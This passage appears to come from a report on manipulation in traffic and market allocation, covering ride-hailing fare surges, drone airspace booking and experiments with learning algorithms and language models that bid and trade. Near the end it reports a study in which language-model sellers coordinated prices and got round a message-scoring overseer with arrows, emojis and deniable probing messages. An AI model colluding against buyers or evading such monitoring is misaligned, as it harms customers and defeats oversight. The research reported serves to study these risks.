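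Even a small group of drivers can profit this way. If ten drivers were waiting for ten passengers at the normal fare of $20, they would earn $200 in total. Now imagine they log off until the fare rises to $30. If two passengers give up and take the train, the drivers share eight fares worth $240. If four give up, the drivers share only $180, less than if they had stayed online. The trick works where passengers have few alternatives, such as late at night with luggage.

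Malte Schröder, David-Maximilian Storch and co-authors (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a game-theoretic model to work out when drivers profit from withholding rides. They then examined fares at 137 locations in 59 urban areas on six continents. They separated slow fare changes, such as those during an ordinary rush hour, from short, sharp surges, and found locations where the surge pattern resembled that at Reagan National.

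Fares are indirect evidence of manipulation, because the researchers could not see who had logged off or why. A late plane carrying 200 passengers may also cause a sudden surge. At Reagan National, the drivers' reported behaviour supports the interpretation that they manipulated fares, but where fares are the only evidence, the pattern is only a reason to investigate.

The drivers' agreement is also easy to break. A driver who logs back in a little early may be sure of a $30 fare, while the others risk being left without a passenger. The agreement probably holds better because airport drivers wait in the same place and meet day after day, which is the condition for sustained collusion described earlier. A single owner of all ten cars would need no agreement, as at a junction.

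The app's operator could raise prices more slowly when the number of drivers drops, or ignore drivers who disappear and return within minutes. But slower price increases would also bring fewer drivers to a real shortage. The operator faces the same trade-off as the FAA, whose rationing by schedule is safe from false reports because it ignores all reports, including true ones.

### Reserving airspace for drones

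Drone traffic is the closest match to the reservation junction because software books blocks of space and time for competing companies. The European Union's 2021 regulation on U-space, its airspace for managed drone traffic, requires operators to get an authorisation for each flight. Some flights, such as emergency services flights, have priority, and requests of equal priority are handled first come, first served.

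In the United States, drone companies exchange flight plans through their own traffic services, following an industry standard. A company filing a plan must avoid conflicts with equal-priority plans that others filed earlier. In 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas in this way, and in August 2025 it proposed rules for services that coordinate such flights.

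This rule works badly when some businesses know their plans much earlier than others. On Monday, a surveying company can book a block of airspace over a valley for an hour on Friday. A delivery company learns at 10:05 on Friday that a customer wants a meal by 10:20, and its drone needs to cross the valley for 40 seconds. The drone has to wait or go round, even if the surveyor's aircraft is at the far end or has not taken off yet.

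The surveyor has not misreported anything, but if booking is free, it has no reason to ask for less space than it might need, and a competitor of the delivery company might book the valley just in case. This resembles what the Sydney airport company complained about, except that software can make and cancel bookings all day. Competing operators have not shared airspace long enough to show how common such overbooking would be. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would need care here too, because flying an empty drone to protect a booking costs far less than flying an empty airliner.

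Landing sites are scarcer than airspace, and researchers have proposed auctions for them. Pan-Yang Su, Chinmay Maheshwari and co-authors (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility*, designed one for small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Each operator reports how much it values different movements of its fleet. The mechanism chooses the movements with the highest total value, after subtracting a cost for congestion, within each site's limits on arrivals, departures and parking. It sets payments so that no operator gains by misreporting.

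As with fleet-level bids, the manager has to know who owns each aircraft, and two operators could still collude. The design has not been used in the field, and airlines' experience suggests that companies may resist it. Schummer and Vohra list several objections to selling airport slots for money during bad weather, including that small communities could lose their flights and that airlines would have a new reason to hold slots in the hope of a better price.

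### How far the field evidence reaches

Manipulation becomes known only when somebody notices it and has a reason to report it. The ride-hailing drivers were noticed because passengers saw fares jump, but when an airline releases a slot 20 minutes late, the record looks like ordinary operational disruption. Detected cases therefore overrepresent crude methods, and the lack of reported slot destruction is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

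Accusations of manipulation are biased by the accuser's interests. Rex wanted Qantas's slots, and Lufthansa wanted a looser slot rule. Even a neutral observer usually sees only the outcome, such as a cancelled flight or a sudden surge, and has to infer the motive. Changes in the rules provide the most informative evidence, because they should affect manipulation but not bad weather. The steady number of nearly empty British flights is therefore better evidence about the slot rule than the thousands that flew while the rule was suspended.

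Junctions differ from these systems in speed, stakes and repetition, which limits how directly any of this applies to them. The FAA typically runs compression once an hour, and no more often than about every 15 minutes, so airline staff have time to study the situation and FAA staff have time to question a suspicious report. A junction auction that closes every two seconds leaves people no time to do either.

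At $25 a minute, saving ten minutes is worth $250 to an airline, which may justify an employee's attention. A driver at a junction stands to gain only a few cents, too little to bother with. But for bidding software installed in a million cars, a trick that gains 2 cents a trip is worth $20,000 each time every car makes a trip.

Airlines also know each other and expect to deal with the FAA for decades. Ball and colleagues attribute much of the reform's success to roughly monthly meetings at which airlines and officials worked out the new rules together. An airline caught with dummy flights would have had to explain itself at the next meeting. A city could hold such meetings with a few taxi companies, but not with every commuter who uses a junction. The makers of the commuters' bidding software might also be the only people able to explain what it had been doing.

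## Experiments with learning algorithms that bid

Most of the simulated cars described so far followed fixed rules. A learning agent is given only a goal, such as the largest gain for its passenger, and it tries different bids and repeats the ones that work best. Because it learns from earlier auctions, even its maker may be unable to predict its bids. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from models of online advertising, retail pricing and electricity markets, where software already bids or sets prices.

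### Low bids without an agreement

Q-learning is one of the simplest learning methods. The agent estimates what each possible bid will earn in the long run. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally makes a random one in case another bid is better. After each auction, it moves its estimate for the bid it made slightly towards the latest result.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents compete for identical items in 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. On a scale where each item was worth 100 cents to both agents, they could bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5. Under a second-price rule, both agents ended up bidding 95 cents, so the seller earned 95 cents an auction. Under a pay-as-bid (first-price) rule, the seller earned an average of 24 cents.

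Cartel theory suggests the opposite, because patient bidders can sustain a cartel more easily under a second-price rule. But these agents bid low because of the way they learned. They could not run a cartel, because they kept no record of their rival's bids and so could not punish a rival for breaking a deal.

The table shows what happens under pay-as-bid when both agents start at 30 cents. A coin toss settles ties, so each agent wins half of them.

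| Agent 1's bid | Agent 2's bid | Agent 1's average gain | Agent 2's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 35 | 30 | 65 | 0 |
| 35 | 35 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Agent 1 tries 35 cents and starts winning every auction. Agent 2 tries other bids until it is also bidding 35 cents. Each agent now gains 32.5 cents on average, but its estimate for a 30-cent bid still reflects the time when that bid earned 35 cents. Both agents therefore try lower bids again. If they do so at about the same time, they settle back at 30 cents.

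Under a second-price rule, agent 1 pays its rival's bid of 30 cents whether it bids 35 or 95, so it has no reason to stay close to that bid. The next time the two agents bid the same amount, that amount tends to be higher, and their bids gradually rise to 95.

Agents might also get stuck at low bids because they stop experimenting too soon. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in which the agents kept choosing about one bid in a thousand at random. Under pay-as-bid, the agents still bid low most of the time, though they moved from one low bid to another.

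Pay-as-bid auctions became almost fully competitive in 500 simulations where the seller revealed the lowest bid that would have won. Each agent could then work out what all its other bids would have earned. For example, an agent that had just tied at 35 cents could see that a bid of 30 cents would have earned nothing and a bid of 40 cents would have earned 60 cents. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

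Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could backfire with agents that remember past bids, because such agents could use it to check whether a rival was keeping to a deal. An operator would need to know what kind of agents it faced before deciding what to reveal.

### Lying to your own agent

A principal who delegates her bidding to an agent has to tell it how much winning is worth to her. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) examines whether she should report that value truthfully.

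Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single bid, repeated every time, would have earned. If an agent earned 20 cents over 100 auctions and the best constant bid would have earned 30 cents, its regret is 10 cents. A regret-minimising agent learns to bid so that its average regret per auction falls towards zero. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight and raises the weights of bids that would have done well in the latest auction. The agent then picks its next bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

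In the simulation, two such agents bid on behalf of Ann and Ben in repeated second-price auctions for an item worth 100 cents to her and 50 cents to him. If Ann and Ben had bid honestly for themselves, Ann would have won and paid 50 cents. Ann's agent also won almost every time, but it paid only about 27 cents on average.

Ann's agent soon learns that bids above 50 cents always win. After that, Ben's agent loses no matter what it bids, so it can't learn from its results to prefer 50 cents to 10. It keeps bidding various amounts between 0 and 50 cents, and Ann pays that amount each time.

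Now suppose the item is worth only 40 cents to Ann. If she tells her agent the truth, it loses almost every auction and she gains nothing. If she tells it that the item is worth 100 cents, it behaves as before, winning almost every auction and paying about 27 cents, so Ann gains about 13 cents an auction. Because she lies, almost every item goes to her even though she values it 10 cents less than Ben does.

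This is consistent with the proof that honesty is the best policy in a second-price auction, because that proof takes the other bids as given. In any single auction, Ann would still do at least as well by bidding 40 cents, and her agent sometimes pays nearly 50 for an item worth 40 to her. But its constant high bids stop Ben's agent from learning which bids work, and Ann gains more from Ben's low bids in later auctions than she loses by overpaying in some of them.

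Bigger lies lower the price further. If Ann claims a value of 1,000 cents, her agent will hardly ever bid below 50, even in the first few auctions. Ben's agent then learns almost nothing, and the average price falls towards 25 cents, half of Ben's reported value. The trick fails if Ben's reported value is about twice Ann's true value or more, because she then pays more on average than the item is worth to her. If both principals exaggerate greatly, the winner can therefore lose money.

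A passenger could try this at a junction by overstating her delay cost in her car's settings. The intersection manager would receive only the bids, and an inspector examining the agent would find that it was following its instructions.

Pay-as-bid removes this incentive for a large class of agents called mean-based, which rarely make bids that have done poorly on average. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two such agents settle into a stable pattern, the one whose principal reported the higher value wins and pays roughly the other principal's reported value. A second-price auction in which the agents bid the reported values would give the same result, so neither principal gains by lying to her agent. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents brought the seller much less revenue under pay-as-bid, probably because they could not see what other bids would have earned them.

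Even a pay-as-bid auction can fail when it sells several places at once. Kolumbus and Nisan studied two advertising slots, one worth twice as much as the other, and two principals with the same valuations. In equilibrium, one principal reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 54% of the true value. The seller then gets 11% of what the slots are worth, compared with 31% when both report honestly, and the principals keep the rest. Each principal would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money. The analysis relies on a formula that matches the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive from theory. An auction for places in a crossing order would have a similar structure.

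Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), extends the argument beyond auctions. In one example, two firms' agents decide how much to produce, each unit costs 0.5 to make, and the market price is 1 minus the total output. With honest instructions, each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 0.375, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. If both firms misstate their costs to their own best advantage, each earns only 1/50, or 0.02, which is less than if both had told the truth.

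*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes repairing truthful auctions by letting low bidders occasionally win at random, so that their agents keep getting evidence about which bids work. After enough auctions, every agent bids the value its principal reported, whatever the others report, and the principals then do best by reporting honestly. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to someone other than the highest bidder.

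### Strategy or failed learning

Economists disagree about whether agents that settle on favourable prices are colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which agents reward cooperation and punish undercutting, from spurious collusion, in which they fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Much of the debate concerns a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents remembered the previous prices and learned to charge well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

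Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and in 98% of pairs they returned to their earlier pattern after a forced price cut. The researchers then switched off learning and tested whether the agents were really punishing each other.

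When one agent was forced to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Each agent also played against a program designed to keep prices high until the agent undercut it, and then to compete forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it. When agents from different pairs played each other, about 80% of the price increase disappeared.

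A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best undercutting plan would have raised an agent's profit by an average of 17.5%, and the agents never found it. In a check on five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, the missed gain was 10.4%.

High prices of this kind benefit both owners at their customers' expense, but they arise because neither agent has learned to pursue its owner's interests well. An owner who installed a more capable agent could profit by undercutting the rival, at least until the rival's agent adapted.

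More capable agents may also learn to collude by punishing rivals that undercut them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. In 36% of the cases tested, the agents kept prices high and punished one-period undercutting severely enough to make it unprofitable. This punishment is better evidence of strategy than high prices alone, but undercutting for longer might still have been profitable, as it was against the Q-learning agents.

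### Parameters and learning times

Whether learning bidders collude also depends on how they are designed. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids, but the effect disappeared when the two Q-learning agents had different settings or when a Q-learning agent faced an agent that used another common learning method. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), enough random experimentation prevents Q-learning agents from colluding on prices, and there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

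Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied many features of the auction and the agents at once. For Q-learning agents with fixed values, revenue was almost the same under first-price and second-price rules, and the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions earned more from contextual bandits, which learn the best bid for each situation, while first-price auctions earned more from pacing agents, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions. A result for one type of agent may not hold for another, including the language models that bid in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

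The pacing result matters for junctions because Carlino and colleagues' "fair" wallet is a simple pacing agent. It may bid 50 cents when crossing first is worth 80 cents to its passenger, to save money for later junctions. An operator might mistake these low bids for collusion and switch to a second-price rule. Rawat's results suggest the switch could lower the operator's revenue further.

Another objection is that the agents learn too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about a million periods, which is 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick's needed about 50,000, or nearly six years. Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after they and their nearby competitors adopted pricing software. Stations that adopted it when their competitors did not saw no significant change. This is consistent with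 learned collusion, but we cannot tell from margins what the software learned.

A junction auction that closes every two seconds would complete 50,000 rounds in 28 hours and a million in 23 days. The objection about learning times is therefore much weaker for junctions than for petrol stations, provided the same bidders keep competing against each other.

### Agents that avoid dominated choices

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broad class of agents that cannot keep prices high in a standard market model. These domination-avoiding agents almost never make a choice if another would have done better in nearly every past round. For example, if charging 1.60 would have earned more than charging 1.90 in 99 of the last 100 rounds, the agent learns to stop charging 1.90.

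When both sellers use such agents, the agents first stop charging the highest prices. Once neither agent charges them, the next-highest prices start to lose to lower ones in nearly every round, so the agents drop those too. This continues until the agents almost always charge close to the competitive price.

The proof for prices covers two identical sellers who choose from a fixed list of prices, in a market where the cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. Both agents must be domination-avoiding. The result describes the agents' long-run behavior, with no limit on how long they take to reach it.

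Many standard methods qualify, including multiplicative weights and every mean-based method. Low regret is not enough by itself, because Nisan and Zerah construct regret-minimising agents that move together between a high price and a much higher one, in proportions such that neither agent could earn more by charging any constant price. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents do not qualify either, because they take future profits into account. An agent that expects a price cut to start a price war may keep its price high even though a cut would earn more today.

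The theorem gives little protection in the auctions described earlier. It rules out a bid only if some other bid does better against everything the rival might do. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's pay-as-bid auction, bids of 30 and 35 cents both earn nothing when the rival bids 95. A bid of 95 would earn a little in that case, but when the rival bids 5 it earns far less than a bid of 30 does. No bid beats another in every case, so the theorem rules out none of them. In the second-price auction, Ann's and Ben's agents are domination-avoiding because they use multiplicative weights, yet Ann still pays 27 cents instead of 50.

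Principals also choose their own agents, and a fleet owner who expects to profit from collusion has a reason to pick a far-sighted one. An operator that wanted domination-avoiding agents would therefore have to require them and check that fleets used them.

### Learned collusion in an electricity market

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to distinguish tacit collusion from ordinary market power. Their model had four generating companies on a small network. Over 100,000 market rounds, each company's agent learned what price to ask for its power. They simulated 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs, and whether the power lines had limits.

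Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines had limits. That could happen without collusion, because a company can charge more when the lines cannot carry enough of its rivals' power. The researchers therefore chose three suspicious cases and applied three criteria:

- **Punishment:** when one company starts to maximise its immediate profit, the others lower their asking prices for a while and then return to their old ones.
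- **Dependence on foresight:** the behaviour weakens when agents have little memory and care little about future profits.
- **Tempting deviations:** a company could gain at first by changing its bids, but would end up with less once the others responded.

The two cases with low demand met the punishment and deviation criteria, although in one only two of the three rivals punished the deviating company. The case with medium demand met neither criterion, so the researchers attributed its high prices to the limits on the power lines.

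The evidence on foresight is mixed. The researchers expected short-sighted agents to ask for less, but the agents' asking prices did not consistently fall. The punishment did disappear in the low-demand cases. The researchers count this as support for collusion, but it also suggests that the network would have kept prices high without collusion.

The researchers picked the cases that looked most suspicious, so the result of two out of three does not show how common collusion would be. The training method also used information about the whole market to evaluate each agent's choices, although the finished agents bid without communicating. Rival companies would be unlikely to share that information, but a software supplier that trained agents for all of them might have it.

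### What would carry over to vehicle fleets

Two taxi companies that dominate a route would resemble the pairs of agents in these experiments. Even in a city with thousands of cars, only the few at the front of their lanes may be able to bid in any one auction. Private cars would make low bids harder to sustain. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an outsider that bid at random, the two learning agents mostly bid 60 or 65 cents in pay-as-bid auctions, although bidding 50 would have earned them the most.

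Private cars might not bid independently, though. One commuter's car takes part in too few auctions to learn much, so the software's maker would probably pool the results from all its customers. If two makers supplied the software for most cars, many auctions would in effect have only two learning bidders.

Fast feedback would help these programs learn, but traffic is less regular than the experiments, most of which kept each bidder's value fixed. A passenger may be in a hurry on Monday and not on Tuesday. Learning by bidding at random also makes real passengers wait, so a company would probably do most of its training in simulation. The agents might then behave differently from how they did in training when they met a rival's software on the road.

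Shared software would remove that obstacle, because two companies that license the same program would have agents with identical settings, possibly trained against each other. Low bids and high prices appeared under these conditions. They largely disappeared when Bichler and colleagues varied the agents, or when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents with others they had not trained against. The program could also try new bids in both fleets at the same time. In some pricing models, such correlated experiments raise prices without any threats, and in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) the correlation arises even when firms experiment independently.

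Competition authorities already pursue collusion through shared software. Rawat cites the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose pricing software landlords use to set rents. But Rawat reports that no authority has punished companies for collusion that their separate programs learned independently, because competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement.

Before admitting a fleet's agent, a junction operator could test it for learned collusion by switching off its learning and having it bid in simulation against rivals trained elsewhere. If the agent's low bids won far less often against those rivals than against its usual ones, the low bids probably depended on which rivals it faced. The test would not expose a passenger who had overstated her delay cost to her agent, because that agent would bid high against any rival.

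## Experiments with language models that bid and trade

The learning agents in the previous experiments started with no information about auctions and improved by trial and error. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has already been trained on textbooks about auctions and takes instructions in ordinary language. A passenger could tell it to get her to the airport by nine without overspending, and it could start bidding immediately. How it bids depends heavily on the model and the description of the task.

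### Bidding in a second-price auction

A bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; latest version September 2026) tested whether five language models do this. In each auction, three copies of one model bid for an item. Each copy received the rules, a private value between $0 and $49, and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. It took part in only one auction, so it could not learn from experience or build up a deal with the others.

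The table shows the average gap between bids and the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. Under the first-price rule, the best bid with three bidders is two-thirds of the bidder's value. In the ascending clock auction, the price rises in 50-cent steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. "Related values" means that the bidders' values had a common component.

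| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values | Ascending clock, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | Too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | No bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | Too few bids |

Most of the models' figures are based on 87 to 291 bids, but Claude's figure for the clock auction is based on only 46. Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures from summary statistics in published experiments with paid participants, so small differences between people and models mean little.

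People and models also tend to err in opposite directions. In the main human experiment on second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. When GPT-4o's bid differed from its value by more than 2%, the bid was too low 81% of the time, and Gemini always bid too low. Only Claude mostly bid too high, as people do.

In a single second-price auction, a low bid saves no money and can lose a crossing that the passenger should have won. This mistake hurts the passenger, but an operator who saw only the low bids might suspect a cartel.

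GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, almost never made this error. Newer models would presumably do at least as well with a rule this simple. Smaller and cheaper models may not, and a carmaker might prefer one that can run inside the vehicle.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed-bid VCG auctions with each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. With a single item, VCG is the same as a second-price auction. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was exactly 90.

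The right bidder won every time with both models, but the test was easy to pass because any bid above 65 would have beaten an honest rival, and the winner would have paid the same price. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80. An operator who checked only whether slots went to the right vehicles might therefore not notice that a change of model had made the bids less reliable.

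Llama 4 Scout at first appeared to bid less truthfully than it did, because it numbered the steps of its reasoning and the researchers' program took the first number in its reply as the bid.

### How wording changes the bids

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked for ways to make models bid more honestly. They chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models understood the task but still made mistakes. Each auction again had three bidders with values from $0 to $49. In sealed second-price auctions, average bids fell short of value by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma). In the clock version, the shortfalls ranged from $0.10 to $1.20.

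A clock auction makes it easier for a bidder to see that honesty is its best strategy. Staying in cannot hurt while the price is below the bidder's value and cannot help once the price is above it. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof, meaning that wherever an agent might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing. With a sealed bid, the agent has to compare its options separately for each set of bids its rivals might make.

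Clock auctions require many decisions, which is a drawback at a junction. A bidder who values the item at $49 has to answer almost 100 times as the price climbs in 50-cent steps, and a language model could hardly do that in a two-second auction. GPT-5-mini never completed the clock auctions run by Shah and colleagues, because it stated the right strategy instead of answering step by step.

Explaining the sealed-bid rule better is quicker. Zhu and colleagues asked each bidder to write a short plan before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense under a pay-as-bid rule but gains nothing under a second-price rule. They then tried 20 changes to the instructions. The table shows the average difference between bid and value, in dollars, for five of those changes.

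| Addition to the instructions | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| An outline of what happens if you win or lose | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Think about what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| You are averse to risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two additions reduced errors in all four models, although the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of changes tested. Asking the models to think about their rivals made the bids worse. Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models and found that they already bid close to truthfully, so better wording could do little to improve their bids.

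The written plans did not reliably show whether an addition had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the first addition repeated its point, yet the bids improved. The request to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned the worst case from 2% to 43%, but the average error did not clearly change. An inspector who read agents' explanations without comparing their bids with their passengers' values could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

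A similar explanation helped in a scheme without money, in which simulated students ranked four schools. Honest ranking was each student's best strategy, but the models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only moves an application on to the next choice cut this to 0.2%. A reservation scheme that asks vehicles to rank time slots could easily include a similar sentence.

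The size of a model's errors can vary between similar experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash bid an average of $1.63 too low in the sealed auctions of Zhu and colleagues, while its average error in the very similar auctions of Shah and colleagues was 3%, or about 74 cents. The advantage of clock auctions over sealed bids is more robust, since it appeared in both studies for every model with enough data.

The closing rule also affects when models bid. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o bid in a marketplace modelled on eBay, where bidders can raise their maximum bids until the auction ends. With a fixed closing time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period. When a late bid extended the auction, only 7% did. A junction cannot keep extending an auction while cars approach, so agents that can revise their bids may well wait until the last moment.

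### Values that depend on the prompt

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents a theorem stating that VCG payments cannot guarantee honesty among language-model agents whose preferences depend on their prompts. The same model may prefer different outcomes under different prompts. According to the theorem, there is always some choice of prompts that gives at least one agent a reason to misreport.

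The premise describes an ordinary change of values. An agent's delay cost is higher when its passenger says she is late for a flight than when she says she is going shopping, and that does not make the agent misaligned. VCG only requires the agent to report what the crossing is worth on this trip. Guo's argument also assumes that the agent knows its own values under the prompt it has received, so those values are settled when it bids.

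The proof reaches its conclusion because the payment formula has the wrong sign. VCG charges an agent for the harm it causes others, but Guo's formula pays the agent for that harm. For example, suppose an agent gains 2 cents if the north road goes before the east road, and the other agents together gain 3 cents from the same order. If the agent reports honestly, the north road goes first and the agent pays nothing. If it pretends to strongly prefer the east road, it gives up its 2 cents, but Guo's formula pays it 3 cents for the harm to the others.

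Under true VCG payments, it must also pay 3 cents for the harm it causes the others. Under Guo's formula, it receives 3 cents instead, so the lie leaves it 1 cent better off. With the sign corrected, the misreport in the proof can never be profitable, because an honest report leads to the outcome with the highest total value.

Prompts can still cause problems that VCG does not address. A software maker could secretly instruct its agents to favour routes past its advertisers' shops. VCG would give such an agent a reason to report its preferences honestly, but those preferences would not be the passenger's. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the instruction to be averse to risk left the item's value unchanged but made the models worse at bidding that value.

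Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of VCG. The clock experiments support this advice better than the theorem does, because they show that such mechanisms reduce mistakes. Guo still expects some mistakes, estimating from 500 games that GPT-4 would depart from the honest strategy in up to about one action in six.

### Sellers who can send messages

Agents that meet repeatedly can collude as well as misjudge their own bids. Most experiments on collusion between language models use sellers who raise prices, but two fleets that agree to bid low at a junction would face the same temptation as those sellers to break the agreement.

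*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by GPT-4.1 in the main experiments. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could offer to trade one lot, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The sellers' instructions were to make as much profit as possible for their company by the last round.

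The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they could not. They never suggested in the prompt that sellers use the messages to fix prices. In further sessions with messaging, they added an overseer, a threatening note from the seller's chief executive, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
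| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 | $450 |

When sellers could send messages, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices drew closer together. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the sellers' private reasoning and found more signs of coordination. The effect on actual trades is less certain, because the intervals for the average price with and without messages overlap.

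The sellers did not clearly benefit either. Their average profit was lower with messages, apparently because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 80 without. Each missed trade wasted $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. The apparent cartel was therefore partly a coordination failure, since the agents tried to collude but did it badly.

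Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a sign of collusion. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone could trade at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is only the midpoint. A price of $96 might therefore come from each seller bargaining hard independently.

This matters most for the chief executive's note, which warned the agent that it would be decommissioned if it did not maintain healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about $96 with or without an overseer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the note may simply have made every seller reluctant to lower its price. A fleet owner who writes an aggressive prompt could similarly raise prices without any agent proposing a deal.

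The overseer read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. Sellers were told in the prompt that they could lose their licences, and after one top score the sellers were limited to five characters per message. Some then sent arrows or emojis to signal which way prices should go. One planned a message that would sound out the others without looking like price fixing. Average prices were close to those in the sessions without messages, so the overseer may have worked mainly by cutting off the conversation.

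In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 per lot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63, and a mixture of the two $89.37. The intervals overlap here too, but GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more in their reasoning, and Claude sellers were more willing to lower their prices to make a sale.

Agents can also miss gains when they bargain without any sign of collusion. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other, so giving each agent all of its favourite would have produced the most value. An even split produces 75% of that maximum. When the agents bargained freely, their deals averaged 75% of the maximum with Llama 3.1 8B and 76% with Llama 4 Scout, over 30 attempts with each model. A fixed message format and a program that checked each message raised the averages to 78% and 83%.

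### High prices without messages

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, found that language models can keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this continues when the sellers are more numerous or differ from one another. Their main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

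Each seller had a cost of $1 per unit and was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with a δ of 0.95. It could see its own past prices, sales and profits, and its rivals' prices, but not the demand formula. Keppo and colleagues counted prices as settled when all sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row.

The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition pushes prices lower when there are more sellers. The table's competitive and monopoly prices for three or more sellers come from applying the paper's demand formula to those markets.

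| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Excess over competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | $1.92 |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | $2.05 |
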